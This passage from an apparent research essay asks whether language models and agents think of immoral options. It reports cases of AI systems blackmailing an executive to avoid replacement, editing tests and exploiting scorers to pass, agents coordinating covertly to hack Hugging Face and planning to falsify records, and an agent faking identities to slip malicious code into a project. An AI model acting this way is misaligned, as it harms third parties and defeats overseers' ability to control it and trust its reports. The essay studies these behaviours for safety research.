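The models' lists would have to be as long as people's, however. People came up with about 7 to 10 options per problem, and their least moral ideas tend to come late. A model will write 50 if asked, and might suggest theft late in the list only because it had run out of other options. Paris-Colombo and colleagues avoided this problem when they had models list animals by drawing the models' list lengths from the human ones, and the same method would work here.

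A few hundred options would be enough for a rough answer. If 2% of the options on human lists were immoral and a model had the same rate, the chance of finding none among 300 of its options would be

0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 400. This treats the options as independent, which they aren't quite, because a list that includes one crime may well include another. It would be safer to collect many short lists than a few long ones.

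The choice of problems matters more, and new situations would test a model better than well-known ones. The Heinz problem comes from a famous dilemma in psychology about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, so a model that suggests theft might only be completing a story it has read many times. The Josh problem may have the same flaw, because it has appeared in several papers about immoral options.

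A low count would still cover only what the model wrote down, and Carla would hand in the same list as Ana.

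## How to tell an absent option from a rejected one

Researchers can only find out whether Carla thought of hijacking a car by asking her. With a language model, they can also repeat the same question ten thousand times without earlier attempts affecting the answers, calculate the probability the model assigns to any sentence, read its reasoning trace, and examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

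### Asking the same question many times

The simplest approach is to ask a model about the broken-down car in n separate conversations and count the answers that suggest hijacking. If each answer does so with probability p, the chance of getting at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per answer | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
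| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If a model suggests hijacking once in 1,000 answers, a researcher who samples only 100 will probably conclude that the option is absent, although a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include it.

The formula also gives an upper limit on p when hijacking never appears. The chance of getting no hijackings in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 answers without a hijacking, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, and after 10,000 that it is below 0.03%. More answers would lower the limit further, but no number of them would bring it to zero.

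*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, its observed frequency is almost always zero, however small the probability is. Ten thousand answers without a hijacking are about as likely from a model that suggests one in a million answers as from a model that suggests one in a trillion. Over a billion requests, though, the first model would suggest about a thousand hijackings and the second almost certainly none.

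The count also depends on how the researcher words the question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests have a small but non-zero chance of producing an answer that the model usually withholds, and that much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chances. For n different requests, each with its own probability, the formula becomes

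P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose 999 of 1,000 wordings of the traveller's question never lead to a hijacking, but one that reads like the start of a thriller leads to one half the time. A researcher could ask one of the ordinary wordings a million times and never get a hijacking. The 3/n limit would be correct for that wording but far too low for the one that reads like a thriller.

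Jones and colleagues also offer a way to estimate risks too rare to observe. They measure p for a sample of requests, convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method could be applied to wordings of the traveller's question, but a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which wordings are in the sample.

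### Whether absence is a matter of degree in people

For a language model, then, an option's absence is a matter of degree. The same could be true of people. Hijacking never crossed Ana's mind when her car broke down, but in Morris and colleagues' two-stage model, any action with a cached value above zero has some chance of coming to mind, so she might have thought of it on another evening.

This is hard to test because Ana would remember the question and her first answer if someone asked her again, so researchers usually ask many people once each. If 1% of them suggest hijacking, everyone may have a 1% chance of thinking of it, or one person in a hundred may think of it every time and the rest never. Exclusion would be a matter of degree in the first case and absolute for 99% of people in the second.

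Researchers can tell these cases apart in a model because it starts each conversation afresh. But this also makes it hard to compare models with people, because a thousand answers from one model are more like Ana's answers on a thousand evenings than answers from a thousand travellers.

### The probability of a supplied option

A researcher can supply a hijacking instead of waiting for the model to produce one. The researcher gives the model the traveller's question followed by a sentence such as "She could hijack a passing car," then reads off the sentence's probability, much as Hu and colleagues did with their improbable and impossible endings. This avoids the main limit of sampling, because a single run can measure even a one-in-a-billion probability.

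However, the result applies to a sentence, and the same option can be put in many ways. The traveller could "take a stranger's car" or "make a driver get out", so

P(option) = Σ P(wording)

where the sum covers every wording of the option. Jones and colleagues warn that the probability of one specific output is quick to compute but may not reflect how likely the model is to convey the same content in some other form. Even "She could hail a taxi" may be improbable in exactly those words. The hijacking sentence is therefore best compared with sentences of similar length and style about harmless actions that are just as unusual.

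A researcher can also ask the model how likely or how sensible hijacking would be. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking with reading the model's probabilities directly, as tests of models' knowledge of language. Asking gave worse results, and the two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. They conclude that a model's failure when asked is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They also regret that many companies restrict access to their models' probabilities, so outside researchers can often only ask.

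Suppose a model says, when asked, that hijacking a car would work but would be wrong, yet gives the hijacking sentence a tiny probability as an answer. The model knows hijacking is an option, but the low probability doesn't show whether it failed to consider hijacking or considered and rejected it, since it wouldn't recommend hijacking in either case.

Researchers could measure the probability the model assigns to hijacking both in its final recommendation and at the point in its reasoning trace where it lists what the traveller could do. Hijacking should be much more probable in the trace than in the recommendation if the model is like Ben, and improbable in both if it is like Ana. The comparison works only if the model writes down the options it considers.

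### What reasoning traces leave out

If a trace contains "she could steal a car, but that would be wrong", the model has generated the option and rejected it. The stated reason may not be why the model rejected it, because models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A trace that never mentions stealing a car is harder to interpret.

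Researchers have studied a related kind of omission by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed that the hint had influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's role, which it did in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint:

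| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the two rule-breaking hints more often than the two social-pressure hints. This suggests that traces may be relatively informative about immoral options. But Young's unauthorised-access hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which made the hint hard to overlook.

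The rates also depend heavily on the method. Scoring the same traces a different way gave 82.6% overall. Young cites an earlier evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

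To see what such rates would mean for hijacking, let c be the probability, before anyone reads the trace, that the model considered it. Let m be the probability that a trace mentions an option the model considered. If the trace doesn't mention hijacking, then

P(considered | not mentioned) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)]

If there is a 50% chance that the model considered hijacking, and a 70% chance that it would mention hijacking if it had, then the chance that it considered hijacking falls to 23% when it doesn't mention it. If the chance of a mention is only 25%, the figure falls only to 43%, so the missing mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't consider hijacking.

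Nobody has measured m for rejected options, and it may well be lower than the rates for hints. The hints changed the models' answers, but rejecting hijacking doesn't change the traveller's choice, since she would have taken the taxi anyway. Some research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. A model can probably reject hijacking without writing anything, unlike a long calculation, which it may have to write out.

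How a model learns of an option may matter too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models. All 15 were more likely to act on a user's preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message. In 28 of 30 comparisons, models were also more likely to do this when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated directly. An agent is likely to discover many immoral options in these ways. For example, nobody would suggest cancelling a stranger's reservation, but the booking system might show that the agent has permission to.

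*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the trace left out important parts of the decision even without an artificially planted hint. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that leading models can use meaningless filler text, identical for every question, to do extra computation before they answer. A model can therefore do computation that affects its answer without leaving a readable record of it, although the study doesn't show that models weigh crimes in this way.

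Final answers leave out far more than traces do. When Young searched both for keywords related to the hint, about 87.5% of the traces contained them but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it.

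### Reading many traces

Reading more than one trace for each question helps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, and tests this by generating many traces for the same question. With 16 traces, the chance that at least one acknowledged a professor's hint was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. If every trace had the same 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 traces would be enough to reach about 90%.

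For hijacking, such a result would be harder to interpret. If 2 traces out of 16 reject the idea of stealing a car, we know the model can come up with it in response to this question. We don't know whether it silently considered stealing in the other 14 runs or never generated the idea. The same model can be like Ben in one conversation and like Ana in the next, so it may be better to ask how often it resembles each of them than which one it resembles.

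### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers can also examine a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each stage of processing a text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three small open models harmful and harmless requests and compared the resulting internal states. They looked for one pattern that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it.

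The two patterns were distinct. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request mostly resembled its state for other harmful requests. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, its state resembled the one for other harmless requests. To check that the patterns affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues took innocent questions, such as how to "kill the lights", and asked the model whether they could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made the model more likely to answer yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern didn't change its judgement in this way.

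So neither refusal nor compliance proves whether a model recognised harm. Ben rejected the hijacking because he thought it was wrong, but a model might turn an option down without judging it wrong, or judge it wrong and recommend it anyway.

But the experiments don't show whether a model considers options it doesn't report. The user supplied every harmful idea, and the researchers measured how the model responded. They did not look for harmful ideas that the model came up with itself while answering a harmless question.

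### Words the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that comes closer. It lists words that a model is in a position to say but may never write. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Let h be its internal state at a middle layer and h_final its state after the last layer, from which it computes the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in h would change h_final, both at that point in the text and later, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

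J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then use J to translate any internal state into scores for words:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn a final state into word scores, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say. This method is called the *Jacobian lens*.

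In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly on the lens, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the lens had picked out something the model was using. In another test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" scored highly although the model wrote only the sentence.

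Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the high-scoring words included "leverage", "threatening" and the beginning of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a sign that the model considered coercion, though it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs.

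This is the closest either study comes to detecting an unreported option, but it is not conclusive because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the lens lists separate words without showing how they fit together. "Blackmail" could mean that the model considered blackmailing the executive, that it noticed someone could, or that it suspected a test about blackmail. Only the first is an option, meaning something the model itself might do. The list also included "assassination" and "murder", which may be further options or just words associated with a story about betrayal and threats.

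The model may also have referred to the option in its reasoning. In 71% of the ordinary runs, it stated there that the scenario was a test, typically calling it a test of its ethics before declining. Showing that the model had the option but didn't report it would require runs in which the lens lists blackmail and the trace that follows never refers to it.

Some evidence suggests that the model was not simply ignoring the possibility of blackmail. When researchers interfered with its internal recognition that the scenario was artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The model could therefore think of blackmail in this scenario, but the altered runs don't establish whether it had considered it in the ordinary ones.

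The evidence for unreported *objections* is clearer. Gurnee and colleagues made the model begin its answer by choosing the option it had earlier preferred less. "BUT", in capitals, then scored highly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the choice. Here the lens revealed a negative reaction that the answer didn't express. However, the question supplied the options, so the model hadn't come up with them itself.

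### How far to trust the lens

The lens can miss an option the model considered, or show one it didn't. Mentioning a concept can make it appear in the readings almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. If a user asks for ways to reach the airport "without stealing a car", the lens may list "steal" because the user wrote it.

A word's absence from the readings does not prove that the option is absent either. When the model continued a passage and broke the lines in the right places, no number words appeared in the readings, although it must have tracked the length of each line. The words appeared when the researchers asked about the length. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass what the lens reads, and concede that well-practised misbehaviour might do so too. If a model rejects crimes through routine processing, the lens might miss the rejection,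 and the model would look as if it had never considered them.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assess the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team studying the internal workings of language models, reports reproducing the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss important things. *Would this change your answer?* is less favourable to such tools in general, having found no uplift from those it tested on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

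The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that people have similar trouble observing themselves. Human introspection is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and people often invent explanations for what they did. When Ana says that hijacking never crossed her mind, she may be honestly mistaken, and nobody can check her account with a lens.

Researchers could first test the lens on cases where they know more about what the model is doing. In some conversations, they would tell the model to silently consider stealing a car and decide against it. In others, they would mention a car theft as a piece of news. If the readings look the same, a word like "steal" in them can't show that the model considered stealing. If they differ, researchers could then try the lens on the plainest version of the traveller's question, which contains no crime, secret or threat. If "steal" scored highly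 there but never appeared in the trace or the answer, the score would be hard to explain as an echo of the prompt.

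## Rule-breaking options in the plans of agents

An agent that cancels a stranger's reservation to get its client onto a full flight must have generated that option. If it leaves the reservation alone, it may have rejected the option or never generated it. The rate of rule-breaking is therefore only a minimum for how often the option came up. An agent that breaks a rule in 54% of its runs generated the option in at least 54% of them, and possibly in all of them.

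Even a high rate of rule-breaking options in an agent's plans is weak evidence about whether the agent excludes such options from consideration if somebody suggested them. A client who writes "I don't care whose seat you take", for example, has almost suggested cancelling someone else's seat. The best-known experiment on harmful agents has a milder version of this problem.

### Blackmail in a company's inbox

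For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had a goal to pursue, and the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Without being asked, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

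In some runs, the model thought of blackmail, called it unethical or risky in its reasoning trace, and sent the threat shortly afterwards. In those runs it was unlike Ana, and also unlike Ben, who decided against the hijacking.

An obvious objection is that the scenario steered the model toward blackmail. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, but this one placed a threat to the model close to a secret about the person behind the threat. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made blackmail unusually salient, and compares it to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. Anthropic also designed the scenario to leave the model almost no harmless way to protect its goal.

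The objection is right about why the models thought of blackmail. A reader of thrillers would think of it at once, and so would a model that predicts how such stories continue. Because the scenario hints at blackmail, it can't show that the same models would think of it in an ordinary office. But the objection doesn't explain why the models went through with it, since a person who notices that a colleague's secret could be useful still has to decide whether to use it.

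The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% where it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that treating the scenario as fiction doesn't fully explain the high rates. However, Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

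Gurnee and colleagues studied a later Claude model in a similar scenario. It never attempted blackmail in ordinary runs, although words related to blackmail scored highly on their lens. So a lower rate of blackmail in a newer model doesn't mean that the model has stopped considering it. Tests without a scenario of this kind are a better guide to whether agents come up with rule-breaking options themselves.

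### Tests that contradict the task

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing, ordinary programming tasks and altered their unit tests to contradict the instructions. Programmers use unit tests, which are short programs, to run their code and compare the result with the right answer. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires that 7 not be prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes has therefore broken the instructions, whether by editing the test, writing code that treats 7 as a special case, or using some subtler trick.

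The tasks were 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 short puzzles. Each task had one version with a single wrong test and another with two contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the puzzles when one test was wrong. It cheated on 54% of the repairs when two tests contradicted each other.

The 76% may include some honest mistakes. A programmer who finds that one test contradicts the instructions might reasonably suspect that the instructions are out of date. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed the test to keep the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. If it was a misunderstanding, the model considered the action without recognizing it as rule-breaking. Honest mistakes are less likely when two tests contradict each other, because no sensible program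 could pass both.

The table gives cheating rates for contradictory tests. The looser prompts instructed the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. The strict prompt also instructed the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to pass.

| Model and tasks | Looser prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
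| GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% | not reported |
| o3, puzzles | over 85% | 33% | not reported |
| GPT-5, repairs | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, repairs | not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | 55% | 50% | a much smaller drop than for the other two |

Clearer instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but made little difference to the repairs. One reason may be that the agent had no way to follow the strict prompt's instruction to stop. The software required a fixed number of turns and reported the failed tests after each unsuccessful attempt. Even an agent that had correctly explained the flaw got the same report again. When the researchers let agents flag the task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repairs fell from 54% to 9%.

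This looks like an effect of the consideration set. GPT-5 had been choosing between cheating and failing, and when flagging became a third option, it usually preferred that. But flagging also ended the run, so agents that flagged had fewer turns to think of a way to cheat. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The agents also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheating runs. Three of these didn't involve editing the tests but still defeated the purpose of the ban. No prompt listed these methods, and the agents devised them from their knowledge of programming. This is better evidence than the blackmail scenario that models think of rule-breaking options unprompted, although the wrongs are much smaller.

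Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated most on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks, although the researchers had expected more cheating on harder ones. They suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated project before it can cheat on it. If so, some rule-breaking options are missing from an agent's plans only because the agent isn't yet capable enough to think of them.

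### Scoring programs as an invitation

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found the same behaviour without looking for it. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and other models exploited errors in the programs that scored their work, which is called *reward hacking*. In one case, o3 had to write fast code but instead wrote code that fetched the correct answer from the scoring program.

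How often this happened depended on the tasks. In one large collection of software tasks, o3 did it in 0.7% of runs. In another, on AI research and development, it did so more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR thinks the difference may arise because agents could read the whole scoring function in the second collection, which made it easier to bypass and may have primed the model to consider bypassing it. The second collection was also harder and used different software around the model.

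If the priming explanation is right, the objection to the blackmail scenario applies well beyond invented scenarios. Real surroundings bring options to mind all the time, even when nobody intends them as a temptation. A scoring function is an ordinary part of a programmer's surroundings, and the airline's booking system would prompt the travel agent in the same way by showing a "cancel" button beside each passenger's name.

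o3 sometimes went for an option that its surroundings didn't offer. In one task, it often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were stored within reach, and wrote code to read them, although there were no stored answers. This resembles the people who thought of their favourite foods after imaginary dental surgery. An option came up because it is usually worth trying, whether or not it suited the situation. METR suspects that o3 picked up the habit in training.

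The traces and the model's answers leave little doubt that o3 could recognize its behavior as unwanted. After one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. OpenAI also shared 25 traces that METR's researchers could compare with what the model had openly written. The reasoning about cheating was much the same in both, so o3 did report the option in these runs.

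METR added various requests to one task, such as not to cheat, but o3 still planned to exploit the scorer in most of the 20 runs for each request. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when told that the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. Zhong and colleagues had more success with o3 on the puzzles, where their strict prompt told the model what to do instead of cheating. Giving the model an alternative may have helped, since "don't cheat" only rules out an option, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

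Commercial coding agents have the same problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by Google's Gemini CLI as well.

### People with money at stake

METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores. They could have earned more by exploiting the scorer, but METR knows of only one case in which somebody did so in the way the models do. This is the most direct comparison of people and agents in this area, because the people had a strong goal, an opportunity and much the same task.

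The result doesn't show that the people never thought of exploiting the scorer. Some may have seen its weakness and left it alone because they wanted to be hired again or would have been ashamed to use it. METR adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did this. If only the cleverer methods had been available, people might have behaved more like the models.

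In the $1,000 study, people suggested only a few immoral ideas, and only after an experimenter kept asking. A person working for a bonus can give up after an afternoon, while an agent with a large budget can keep trying for days. Recording people as they think aloud while attempting an impossible task for a large sum would be informative. Based on these studies, though, people under pressure seem to exploit scorers much less often than o3 did, whatever the reason.

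### Hundreds of agents and one bad idea

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

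Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular weakness, and the instructions said that other methods would not count. The researchers who built the test estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to deceive the scoring system. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but one found a way to leave messages, at first to ask for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

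Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the group came up with the option on its own, but most of the individual agents got it from others. One agent suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face. Another found working credentials and, the next day, a weakness it could exploit. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after that discovery, as the rest read about it on the board.

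In a group that shares its ideas, only one member has to think of an option for the others to learn of it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of thinking of a particular rule-breaking plan, the chance that at least one would think of it is about 70%. A test of a single agent would almost never reveal the plan, but all 1,200 could still learn of it.

The traces show agents considering whether to join the attack, and some rejected options for moral reasons. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating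 people to get access), and the first obeyed.

METR found that ethical concerns seldom limited what the agents did. One agent dealt with such a concern by writing in its trace, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also rejected one form of cheating for a less admirable reason. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, though no such grader existed. They were like Ben if he left the car alone only because a police car was passing. Someone who looked only at their submissions would have thought the agents were showing restraint, when they were in fact researching ways to falsify their own records.

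The agents almost never considered telling a human what other agents were doing. METR searched all the transcripts for this and found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents followed through. One reasoned that it wasn't its task, and others saw no obvious channel and didn't look for one. The honest option was absent from well over 99% of transcripts, while hundreds of agents discussed at length breaking into another company. Humans usually show the reverse pattern, in which the immoral option is the one they don't consider.

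These findings call for caution. The agents may have considered reporting without writing it down, although they seem to have been frank in their traces about far worse things. METR's team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others were an internal research model. Finally, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came from those that had found the message board, so they don't show how many of the rest thought of cheating and decided against it.

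### Deception that nobody requested

Two weeks after the attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a computer security challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

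In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The instructions never mentioned deceiving anyone. OpenAI, describing the same evaluation, adds that the task prompt said which simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work.

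The agent had to find a suitable project, learn who ran it and invent people to win that person over. Nothing in the set-up resembled the executive's affair, so the objection about suggestive scenarios is much weaker here. It still applies to some extent, because a prompt that casts the model as an attacker steers it towards text about attackers, in which fake identities are routine. In the earlier calculation about genres, such a prompt is closer to the opening of a thriller than to a request for travel advice. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

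Impossible tasks again played a part, because faulty prompts in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but says this isn't the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all they needed to solve the challenge properly. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used, so the agents in the ten runs may not all have come up with the idea independently.

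AISI has since moved this kind of test into a simulation, where it can't harm outsiders. A *supply-chain attack* reaches people by tampering with software they rely on. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

That finding doesn't show whether Astra thinks of such attacks more often than the earlier models or rejects them less often. A more capable agent may also get further with an attack, which could raise its rate even if it were no more inclined to attack.

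*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the security company Socket, reports that in some outside tests Astra asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it. This suggests that Astra doesn't always overlook the rule, because an agent that asks has considered that it might not be allowed to act.

### How failure brings options up

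Most of these agents had failed at something before they broke a rule. The two-stage model of human choice explains why this might matter. In the earlier example with invented cached values, hijacking had only a 1% chance of being the traveller's first thought. But if there are no taxis, her friend doesn't answer and the last bus has gone, hijacking is the only option left, even though her values haven't changed.

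An impossible task puts an agent in this position by design, since every honest attempt fails. Suppose the traveller could also phone ahead to say that she will miss the flight, and that this option has a cached value of 20, compared with 1 for hijacking. After the other three options have failed, the chance that hijacking comes to mind next is 1 in 21, whereas without the phone call it would be certain. Giving agents a way to stop in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked like this. Agents don't strictly have cached values, but their probabilities behave similarly if an approach that has just failed becomes less likely to come up again.

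Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of failure more directly. The cheating rate on repairs with contradictory tests, averaged over their models, was 33% when agents could submit only once and 38% when they could submit several times and learn which tests had failed. The increase is modest, so most of the agents that cheated seem to have needed only to see the tests, not to fail them first.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to think of a rule-breaking option, even if nothing it tries fails. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of thinking of one at each step will do so at least once in about 39% of 500-step runs, while a single answer from the same model would almost never contain one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had budgets that let some of them run for days. The one that set up the message board used a shared store to ask for help seven hours after discovering that it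 could write to it.

Selection by success then makes rare options look common. Let r be the share of runs that succeed by breaking a rule and h the share that succeed honestly. Among the successful runs, the share that broke a rule is

r / (r + h)

Suppose an agent succeeds by cheating in 2% of its runs (r). If it also succeeds honestly in 80% of them (h), as it might on an easy task, about 2.4% of its successes are dishonest. On a hard task, where h is 1%, two-thirds of its successes are dishonest, and on a task that can't be done honestly, all of them are. Anyone who runs an agent many times and keeps the best result will therefore mostly keep dishonest successes if the task is hard enough. Training that rewards success selects for cheating in the same way.

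### Ordinary requests

The researchers chose or discovered these cases because something went wrong in them, so we can't assume the same rates in everyday use. o3 exploited the scorer in every run of one task, but in 0.7% of runs across a broad collection of tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's security evaluations cheated at least sometimes, or tried to, by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. It gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Security tests reward getting round obstacles, and an agent asked to compare hotel prices meets fewer of them.

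In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office work. AISI's result points in the opposite direction, but the two are compatible, because a model could break rules less often in routine work and more often when its task is a difficult attack. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits its tests.

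Of all this evidence, the coding tasks are the closest to ordinary requests, but they compare two models and do not measure how often either one thinks of breaking a rule. Flags record only what an agent did. If an agent booked its client onto a half-empty flight, the logs would contain no cancelled reservations and probably no mention of cancelling any. It would be impossible to tell whether the agent lacked that option or just never needed to consider it.

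## Whether pretraining or later training is the source

If a commercial model suggests hijacking a car less often than people do, the cause could be the human text it learned from or what its developer did afterwards. To test this, researchers can compare a base model with its post-trained version, or pretrain several models on deliberately different text and see whether they behave differently. These studies measure numbers, colours and choices between two actions rather than lists of solutions, so applying them to the stranded traveller takes some inference.

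### Value bias before and after post-training

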